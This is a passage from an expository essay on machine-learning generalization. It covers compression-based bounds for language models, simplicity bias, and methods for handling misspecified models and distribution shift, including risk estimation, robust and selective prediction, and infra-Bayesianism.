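The total includes the bits used to encode the early labels, which the network predicts badly. On CIFAR-10, the best network needed fewer bits per label than guessing after about 1,000 examples, but its running total didn't fall below that of guessing until 5,000.

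It is less clear that the difference between the two costs is a description length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes that idea as an intuition that had lacked a rigorous proof. The paper proves that the excess cost of prequential coding is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights, for someone who already has the training inputs and the distribution of networks that the training algorithm produces from them. Someone without those inputs might need a much longer description. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) cautions that such measures concern predictive compression by a particular algorithm, not meaning or internal representations.

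### Guarantees for new documents

A language model can't predict every token correctly, so it needs a version of the Occam bound that allows errors. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the standard inequality

$$R(h)\ \le\ \hat R(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{L\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\hat R(h)$ is the model's average loss on $m$ independent training documents, $R(h)$ is its expected loss on new ones, $L$ is its description length in bits, and $\Delta$ is the range of possible losses.

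Log loss has no upper limit, so Lotfi and colleagues mix the model's predictions with uniform random guessing over the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and guessing gets weight $\alpha$, each token has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$. With $V$ around 50,000 and $\alpha=0.1$, the loss on any token is at most about 19 bits, and mixing raises it by at most about 0.15 bits.

They trained a network with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which has 124 million weights. To make the network compressible, they wrote the changes to some weight matrices as products of two thin matrices, whose entries they determined from a short list of numbers through a random subspace. The bound on the loss was 12.12 bits per token, and the measured loss on held-out text was 10.53. The bound is *non-vacuous*, meaning that it is lower than the loss from guessing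 uniformly, which is 15.62 bits per token.

But compression had badly degraded the model, which often wrote ungrammatical text. The same architecture with ordinary training had a measured loss of 4.35 bits and a bound of 70.76 bits. The guarantee therefore covers a network that typically gave the actual next token about one-seventieth the probability that the ordinary network did.

Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models get better bounds. The improvement is slight, from 12.12 bits at 124 million weights to 12.01 bits at 849 million. The bound on how often the top prediction is wrong did not improve between those two sizes.

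### Guarantees for the next token

A training set has far more tokens than documents, so *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) lets $m$ count tokens. Tokens in a document depend on each other, but the difference between a token's actual loss and its expected loss given the preceding text averages zero, whatever that text is. A sum of such differences rarely gets large, which is enough to prove a similar inequality. With billions or trillions of tokens, the model's description can be much longer, and quantizing the model after ordinary training makes it short enough.

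| Model | Guarantee covers | Bound, bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 architecture, 124 million weights, heavily compressed | new documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, quantized | next tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights, 2 bits each | next tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights, 2 bits each | next tokens | 6.14 | 14.97 |

(LLaMA2 is a family of models from Meta. For the largest one, the paper's main text gives 6.39, which seems to be the figure for the version tuned for dialogue.)

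The quantized GPT-2 writes fluent text. Its bound is about 3.3 bits above the 4.35 bits measured for the ordinarily trained network of the same size. For LLaMA2, the bounds get worse as the model grows because the description gets longer. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 1.2 trillion tokens, the square-root term adds about 1.2 bits for the model with 7 billion weights and 3.6 bits for the one with 70 billion. Storing the larger model's weights more precisely, at 4 bits each, raises its bound to 7.33 bits.

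These guarantees apply only to newly drawn next tokens for passages in the training data, not to new passages. Lotfi and colleagues argue that predicting these tokens still requires real generalization, because many different words can follow the same passage. They approximated the quantity in their bound for GPT-2 models and found a 98 percent correlation with accuracy on other language tasks, but they compared only four models.

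The bound covers more than simple word statistics. For a table that predicts each token from the one before it, the bound was 10.5 bits. A table that uses the previous four tokens has so many entries that its bound was 22.4 bits, worse than guessing. When GPT-2 was limited to four tokens of context, its bound was 7.9 bits.

Lotfi and colleagues tested what compression removes by training GPT-2 networks on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and some random. As the researchers stored the weights less precisely, the networks lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences much sooner than the others. A description too short to hold the facts a network memorized can therefore still hold the patterns it learned.

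### Why the bounds improve with scale

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, proved a tighter bound for next tokens in training passages. Let $\mathcal C$ be the description length per training token, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For a model with $N$ weights of $b$ bits each and $D$ training tokens, it is practically

$$\mathcal C=\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln2.$$

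The expected loss of the quantized and smoothed model is then at most the original model's training loss plus

$$\mathcal C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+\text{the loss from quantization},$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token around the model's own expectation. The largest term is now proportional to $\mathcal C$ instead of $\sqrt{\mathcal C}$, which helps because $\mathcal C$ is small.

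Finzi and colleagues consider a typical case with 20 training tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. They round $\mathcal C$ to 1/9, and the four terms come to about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats. Together they add 1.8 nats to a training loss of about 2. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 11. In practice, the gap between training and test loss is extremely small when a model sees each text only once, so nearly all of the 1.8 nats is slack in the bound.

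For Pythia, a family of models with public training data, the bound at 4 bits per weight improved with model size because larger models had less variable losses and were damaged less by quantization. The bound's two largest terms did not improve because the number of tokens per weight stayed the same.

Finzi and colleagues used prequential coding to test whether the description gets shorter relative to the size of the model. Their estimate of the information in a model grew roughly like $\sqrt N$, so a model with 100 times as many weights and 100 times as much data would need a description only about ten times as long. For the models they tested, the estimated description was still longer than the quantized weights. They expect it to become shorter at around 20 to 30 billion weights, which is beyond the range of their data.

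This estimate isn't strictly an upper bound either. It subtracts the code length of the data under the final model, but a shorter code for the data given that model might exist. In that case the estimate subtracts too much, and the resulting description length is too short. Finzi and colleagues also say that the argument derives low complexity from the shape of the training curve without explaining why the curve has that shape.

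### Do networks prefer simple functions?

One possible explanation is that networks tend to learn simple functions, and real data mostly follow simple rules. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, against the view that every problem needs its own specialised method. The CIFAR-10 figures suggest that real labels are compressible, unlike almost all the labellings in a no-free-lunch theorem.

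They first tested networks designed for photographs on a very different kind of data. They turned tables on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks into images in which each pixel was one column. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation, so a preference suited to photographs should not have helped. Small networks still did well, and compression bounds close to their actual test errors explained most of this performance.

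Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, much as it does under Solomonoff's prior. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, favoured simple sequences more strongly than the much smaller ones.

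GPT-3 could have learned its preference for simple strings from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 networks with random weights. The networks generated binary strings of ten symbols, and they measured each string's complexity by the length of its shortest repeating block. Even without training, the networks produced simple strings exponentially more often than complex ones, and trained networks preferred simple strings more strongly.

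They also fitted a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the square of each term's degree. It roughly matched or beat a low-degree polynomial on small samples and a high-degree one on large samples. One rich family with a mild preference for simplicity can therefore replace several families of different sizes, at least for data like the training data.

There is good evidence that neural networks are biased toward simplicity, but in a narrower sense than low Kolmogorov complexity. The formulas use only three arithmetic operations, and the test of untrained networks measures little more than repetition. Goldblum and colleagues concede that transformers do a limited amount of computation on each input, so these models can't carry out many algorithms that can be written as short programs. On some problems with recursive structure, transformers learn shortcuts that generalize poorly.

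*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects that the effective family can't be simple, because networks can fit random labels. A method that could choose only simple functions would have a high training error on random labels, but networks fit them almost perfectly. This rules out a strict limit on complexity, but training could still prefer simple functions, choosing one when it fits the data and a complicated function otherwise. If so, good performance depends as much on the data as on the network, and one has to measure the description length after training instead of inferring it from the architecture.

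### Training for short descriptions

Ordinary training minimizes only the loss, so it may miss networks with shorter total descriptions. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, as the allowed resources grow, transformers that minimize a suitable description-length objective compress any dataset as well as the best program would, up to an additive constant. The paper also reports potential difficulties in minimizing such objectives, so it doesn't provide a dependable way to find these transformers.

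Kolmogorov complexity also ignores computing time, which limits what a real learner can extract from data. Encrypted text looks like noise to a learner that can't try every key, even if the original text is full of patterns. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) therefore divides the information in a dataset into two parts, which depend on how much computation the learner can use. *Epiplexity* is the length of the program that a learner within that limit would use to model the data, and *time-bounded entropy* is the number of bits still needed to encode the data with that program. Almost all the information in encrypted text would count as time-bounded entropy. The paper estimates epiplexity from networks' loss curves, among other methods, and finds that it is typically orders of magnitude smaller than time-bounded entropy.

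### Short descriptions and new inputs

None of these bounds covers a change in the inputs. Lotfi and colleagues leave generalization beyond the training distribution to future work, and Goldblum and colleagues distinguish it from the problem they address. Like scaling laws, the bounds also apply only to average loss. The smallest LLaMA2 model could meet its bound of 4.28 bits and still have a loss of 18 bits per token, worse than guessing, on 1 percent of the text, because that would add only 0.18 bits to the average.

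A preference for short descriptions can even favour the rule that fails. In the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, the rule based on spurious features had fewer exceptions among the 3,000 training examples than the rule based on core features, so listing its exceptions takes about 1,400 bits rather than 1,900. The shortest description of the training labels therefore uses the spurious features, unless the core rule itself is at least 500 bits shorter than the spurious one.

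## What can be guaranteed without a correct family?

A guarantee for new inputs needs some assumption that connects them to the training data, but it doesn't have to assume that the family is correct. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested accepting that a fully correct family is probably unattainable and using *partially specified* models instead, which make assumptions about some features of the data-generating process and leave the rest open. Other methods estimate the error, limit the worst case or decline to answer some questions, all of which are weaker guarantees than accurate predictions everywhere.

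### A linear mean with unknown noise

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a linear regression in which

$$y=w^*\!\cdot x+v,\qquad \mathbb E[v\mid x]=0,$$

where $x$ is a list of features, $w^*$ contains the coefficients and $v$ is the noise. The model only requires the noise to average zero at every input. The noise can be lopsided, as when nine cars in ten stop 2 metres short of the average and the tenth goes 18 metres past it, and its spread can grow with speed.

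Multiplying the equation by $x$ and taking expectations removes the noise and leaves $\mathbb E[xy]=\mathbb E[xx^\top]\,w^*$. If the features vary enough for the matrix $\mathbb E[xx^\top]$ to be invertible, $w^*$ is the only solution. Replacing the expectations with sample averages gives ordinary least squares.

The same coefficients are best under every input distribution, because any other coefficients $w$ have an expected squared error at input $x$ of

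$$\mathbb E\big[(y-w\cdot x)^2\mid x\big]=\big((w^*-w)\cdot x\big)^2+\mathbb E[v^2\mid x].$$

Only the first term depends on $w$, and it is zero when $w=w^*$.

This still requires the true mean to be linear in the chosen features, so the family of means must be correct. Partial specification would have helped in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment, where only the noise assumption was false, but it doesn't help when a straight line is fitted to a parabola. On $[0,2]$, the errors of the line $2x-\tfrac23$ average zero and are uncorrelated with $x$, as they always are with least squares. But the parabola is $\tfrac23$ above the line at $x=0$ and $\tfrac13$ below it at $x=1$, so the errors don't average zero at every input.

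An analyst can detect this by plotting the errors against $x$, or with White's reweighting test, but only within the range of the data.

### Moment equations and instruments

The condition $\mathbb E[xv]=0$ is a *moment equation*, which states that a certain average is zero at the true parameters. The *method of moments* chooses the parameters that bring the corresponding sample averages as close to zero as possible. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) points out that economists have long used this method to draw causal conclusions without specifying a full likelihood. If there are more equations than parameters and no parameters satisfy them all, at least one assumption is false.

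Sometimes the noise is related to the input. Suppose drivers with good tyres drive faster and also stop sooner at any given speed. A comparison of fast and slow drivers would then underestimate the effect of speed. But if a test track sets each driver's limit at 50 or 60 km/h by tossing a coin, the limit changes the speed and has no connection with the tyres. Economists call such a variable an *instrument*. If the relation is roughly linear over this range, the effect of speed is

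$$\beta=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z,y)}{\operatorname{Cov}(z,x)},$$

where $z$ is the limit, $x$ the speed and $y$ the stopping distance. If the higher limit raises the average speed by 8 km/h and the average distance by 11.2 metres, each extra km/h adds 1.4 metres.

The data show whether the limit changes drivers' speed, but not whether it affects stopping distance in some other way, such as by making drivers more alert. A second instrument that gave a different estimate would reveal a problem, although two instruments with the same flaw could give the same estimate. The value of 1.4 describes a causal effect, but ordinary regression better predicts stopping distance for drivers who choose their own speeds, as long as the connection between tyres and speed doesn't change.

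### Estimating the error without labels

*Unsupervised risk estimation* estimates a model's error on new inputs without labels for them. It can succeed even when accurate prediction is impossible, because the estimate then only has to be large.

Three classifiers that answer yes or no illustrate the idea. Suppose each one is equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent. Let $p_i$ be the accuracy of classifier $i$, and let $a_i=2p_i-1$. If we write the answers as $+1$ and $-1$, the product of the answers from classifiers $i$ and $j$ averages $a_ia_j$. We can calculate this average from how often the two classifiers agree.

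Suppose the first two classifiers agree on 74 percent of the new inputs, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent. The average products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

$$a_1^2=\frac{(a_1a_2)(a_1a_3)}{a_2a_3}=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64.$$

This gives $a_1=0.8$, an accuracy of 90 percent, and the other two accuracies are 80 and 70 percent. With the first two classifiers alone, we would know only the product $a_1a_2=0.48$, which fits accuracies of 98 and 75 percent as well as 90 and 80.

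The square root could also be $-0.8$, which would mean the first classifier is right only 10 percent of the time. Steinhardt and Liang illustrate this with a test set in which the digits 0 and 1 have swapped names. Unlabelled images can't reveal the swap, so one has to assume that the model's predictions still roughly match the correct labels.

Their general method covers many classes and losses such as log loss. It assumes that each input has three parts, or *views*, which are independent once we know the label. The loss must also be a sum of one contribution from each view and a term that doesn't involve the label. Let $h_v(i)$ be the score that view $v$ gives to class $i$, $M_v(i,c)$ the average of that score when the true class is $c$, and $\pi_c$ the share of inputs in class $c$. Independence then implies

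$$\mathbb E[h_1(i)\,h_2(j)\,h_3(k)]=\sum_c \pi_c\,M_1(i,c)\,M_2(j,c)\,M_3(k,c).$$

The left side is an average over unlabelled inputs. Solving these equations, together with simpler ones for single views and pairs, gives the unknowns on the right, and from those we get the expected loss.

The number of inputs needed grows with the number of classes but not with the number of model parameters. The theorem holds even if the model family is misspecified and the relation between inputs and outputs has changed since training.

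Steinhardt and Liang built images by combining pixels from three different pictures of the same handwritten digit, which ensured that the assumption held. They trained a model on 10,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others, dimmed by varying amounts. The estimated loss closely followed the true loss as the dimming increased.

They also used the method to retrain the model without new labels. With little dimming, the retrained model was worse than the original. With heavy dimming it was much better, and close to a model trained on labelled images from the test distribution.

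These results don't show how often real data satisfy the assumption. If the three classifiers were identical copies with an accuracy of 60 percent, they would always agree, and the method would estimate their accuracy at 100 percent. Adding a fourth classifier allows a partial check, because there are then six rates of agreement and only four unknown accuracies. Four identical copies would still pass it. The 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained shared most of their weaknesses, so their agreement would be a poor guide to their accuracy. Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their method and leave open whether the method can work when the views are somewhat dependent.

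### Preparing for a set of test distributions

*Robust prediction* uses the kind of game that Wen and colleagues used to test a model family. The user states a set of possible test distributions, and the method chooses the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss over that set. Suppose predictor A, the earlier model, has an average squared error of 1 for slow cars and 10 for fast ones, and predictor B has an error of 4 for both.

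| Share of fast cars | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.18 | 4 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 4 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 4 |
| 100% | 10 | 4 |

If the set allows up to 20 percent fast cars, the method chooses A and guarantees an error of at most 2.8. If the real share turns out to be 40 percent, A's error is 4.6, so the guarantee fails and B would have been better. If the set allows any share, the method chooses B. Its guarantee then holds whatever the real share is, but B's error is more than three times A's if the share stays at 2 percent.

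The user assumes that the set contains the real test distribution, but neither predictor has to come from a correct family. Unlabelled test inputs can show that the share of fast cars exceeds 20 percent, but not that the errors within each group have changed.

Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, describe a method that takes the test inputs as given and lets an adversary choose the probability of each label. The adversary must reproduce certain averages from the training data. Under log loss, the best defence has the form

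$$\hat P(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\ \theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\right),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ contains the features whose averages must match and $\theta$ contains the fitted coefficients. The fraction is the inverse of the density ratio. If one of two labels has a score $\theta\cdot\phi$ that is 3 higher than the other's, it gets a probability of 95 percent where the density ratio is 1. This falls to 57 percent where the ratio is 10, and to 51 percent where it is 100.

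With many input dimensions, the predictions can become nearly uniform and therefore useless. Importance weighting is the opposite extreme, because it assumes that the reweighted training averages hold for the whole test distribution. Liu and Ziebart propose choosing how far beyond the training region to assume the training averages hold. In a simulated example with 100 data points and 5 percent noise, extending them somewhat beyond that region reduced the test loss, but extending them to the entire test distribution raised it again. Unlabelled test inputs aren't enough to determine the best compromise, and the method still relies on the untestable assumption that the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed.

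A less pessimistic alternative is to treat the shift as random. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) uses a model in which chance makes each kind of example somewhat more or less common in one population than in the other. Both the inputs and their relation to the output can change. The variance of an average over $n$ training examples is then proportional to $1/n+\delta^2$, where $\delta^2$ measures the strength of the shift. If $\delta^2=0.001$, an average over 10,000 training examples is only about as precise as one over 900 examples from the test population, and adding more training examples can never make it more precise than one over 1,000.

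This assumption is partly testable. Across many variables, the differences between the two populations should follow a bell curve that is wider than sampling noise would produce. Sales records from ten shops roughly fit this pattern. But checking how outcomes have shifted requires some outcome data from the new population, and a rough fit doesn't rule out a shift that strongly affects one group.

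### Refusing individual inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies *selective* classification, in which a classifier may decline some inputs. The learner gets labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and the training and test distributions can differ in any way. The family must contain the true rule, and that rule must be the same in both.

Suppose the question is whether a car can stop within 70 metres, and every car follows the formula $3s+s^2$ exactly. The true answer is yes up to 70 km/h. The family contains every rule that answers yes up to some threshold speed and no above it. The training cars all travel at 20 to 60 km/h, so they can all stop in time, and the learner might choose the rule "always yes".

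The algorithm, Rejectron, then searches the family for a rule that agrees with the chosen one on every training example but disagrees on many test inputs. A threshold of 60 km/h is such a rule. Rejectron gives no answer wherever the two disagree and repeats the search until no rule disagrees on more than a small share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs. If the test speeds are spread evenly from 20 to 120 km/h, it gives no answer for nearly all cars above 60 km/h and answers correctly for the rest.

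The method works because the true rule also agrees with the chosen rule on every training example. If the two disagreed on more than an $\epsilon$ fraction of the test inputs, counting only those still being answered, the search would continue. The method needs the test inputs because someone who found a single input that the chosen rule gets wrong could otherwise fill the test set with copies of it.

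With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of test inputs that get a wrong answer is at most $2\epsilon^*$, and the classifier declines at most a share $\epsilon^*$ of inputs from the *training* distribution, where

$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

$n$ is the number of training examples and also the number of test inputs. $d$ is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For threshold rules, $d$ is 1. With a million training examples and $\delta=0.01$, the two limits are about 2.2 and 1.1 percent.

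The classifier has no fixed limit on how many test inputs it declines. In the car example it declines about 60 percent, because 60 percent of the test cars travel at speeds that never occurred in training. A richer family gives the search more rules that might disagree. The family of all functions always contains a rule that disagrees on every test input missing from the training data, so the classifier would decline all of those inputs.

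Misspecification also weakens the guarantee. If the best rule in the family is wrong on a share $\eta$ of both training and test inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below order $\sqrt\eta$. For $\eta=0.01$, that rate is about 10 percent, ignoring constants.

Goldwasser and colleagues trained a variant of the algorithm on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. It achieved high accuracy and abstained mostly on the upper-case letters. They warn against using the method when refusals would mainly affect a group of people missing from the training data, and recommend collecting more varied data instead.

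### Refusing a whole test set

Rejectron must repeatedly find the best-fitting member of the family, which can take an impractical amount of computation even for simple families. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) gives faster algorithms by letting the learner reject the whole test set. If the learner accepts, its classifier must, with high probability, have test error at most $\epsilon$. If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner must accept with high probability.

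Their main method compares the *moments* of the test set, which are averages of products of the inputs such as $x_1^2$ or $x_1x_2^3$, with those of the training distribution. It rejects the test set if any low-degree moment differs too much. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and classifies by the polynomial's sign.

The moments matter because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments of the inputs. If two polynomials of one variable differ by $0.1x^2$, their average squared difference is $0.01\,\mathbb E[x^4]$. This is 0.03 for training inputs with a standard normal distribution and for any test distribution whose fourth moment is also 3. If the test distribution's fourth moment is 300, the average squared difference grows to 3, and comparing the moments detects the change. The proof also requires every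 function in the family to lie between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on the training distribution.

This works for families such as small decision trees and *halfspaces*, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, if the training inputs follow a suitable known distribution such as a Gaussian. It doesn't work efficiently for every correct family. For functions whose output never falls when an input rises, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such learner needs at least $2^{0.04d}$ training or test examples once the number of binary inputs $d$ is large enough. At $d=1{,}000$ that would be about a trillion.

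If the family is not correct, the guarantee for the moment method becomes $32\lambda+\epsilon$, where $\lambda$ is the best joint error from the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. A best joint error of 1 percent allows a test error of 32 percent plus $\epsilon$. Some dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable. If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs but every label is reversed, the learner receives the same kind of data as it would without the reversal, so it has to accept.

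The test for a shift in the inputs therefore can't verify that the labelling rule stayed the same or that the family contains it. Neither this method nor Rejectron needs the training inputs to cover the test inputs, but both still need a nearly correct family.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach beyond classification, giving the first efficient algorithms of this kind for regression with simple classes of neural networks. When the training distribution is bounded, these algorithms run as fast as the best known methods for learning without a shift.

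*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn a learner that rejects whole test sets into one that declines individual inputs. When the original learner rejects a test set, it has in effect found a difference between the training and test inputs. The conversion uses such differences to divide the inputs into regions, and declines those where almost all inputs come from the test set. This implies that, without assumptions about the training inputs, even learning halfspaces in this way is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. The difficulty disappears if the learner can choose inputs and get their labels before it receives the test set.

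*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a stricter error standard for misspecified families, but meeting it is at least as hard as ordinary learning with such a family.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 as a theory of learning and acting when no single hypothesis is true. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is one probability distribution over everything that might happen, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, in its simplest form, is a set of such distributions. The true distribution only has to lie in one of these sets.

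Suppose that every second bit in a sequence is 0 and the others follow no pattern that a program could reproduce. The set of all distributions in which every second bit is 0 contains the true distribution and can be described in one sentence. A learner that uses this set as its hypothesis can predict every second bit without a correct model of the others.

The learner chooses the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\ \sum_i \zeta_i\ \min_{P\in H_i}\ \mathbb E_P^{\pi}[U],$$

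where $H_i$ is a hypothesis, $\zeta_i$ its prior weight and $U$ the learner's utility. So it judges a policy by the worst distribution in each set and averages these worst cases over the sets. If every set contains only one distribution, this is ordinary Bayesian decision-making.

For example, suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the player wins a dollar. If not, the player must bet on red or black, and wins a dollar for a correct bet. A plan to bet on black wins with probability 2/3 for every possible urn, because 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow. A plan to bet on red could win with probability as low as 1/3, if none of the balls are yellow, so the worst-case rule chooses black.

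Now the player learns that the ball is not yellow. If we update each distribution in the set, the probability of black could be as low as 0, while the probability of red is at least 1/3. Under the worst-case rule, the player would now choose red and abandon the original plan.

Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by recording the utility from outcomes that didn't happen. An urn without black balls is the worst case for a bet on black, but it would have paid out on yellow two times in three. Including that payout in the calculation keeps black the better choice. However, the update then depends on the learner's utility, so the learner can't revise its beliefs separately from its goals.

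The theory requires calculating worst cases over sets of distributions for entire histories. This is generally harder than ordinary Bayesian inference, which is already impractical for rich families. A learner with a good worst-case value may also never find out which hypothesis is right, since an early mistake might be irreversible. Data can refute a hypothesis, as a single 1 in the wrong place would in the bit sequence, but no finite record can show that the pattern will continue.

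The guarantee also depends on how large the sets are. Suppose the only constraint in a hypothesis about stopping distances is that the average distance never falls as speed rises. With perfect data up to 60 km/h, where the average is 54 metres, we could conclude only that the average at 120 km/h is at least 54 metres. If the hypothesis also limits the increase to 30 metres for each extra 10 km/h, the average at 120 km/h must lie between 54 and 234 metres. That range contains the true average of 180 metres, but a driver who plans for the worst case would leave 54 metres more than the average car needs. If the limit were 20 metres, the range would end at 174 metres and exclude the true average, although no recording below 60 km/h would contradict the hypothesis.
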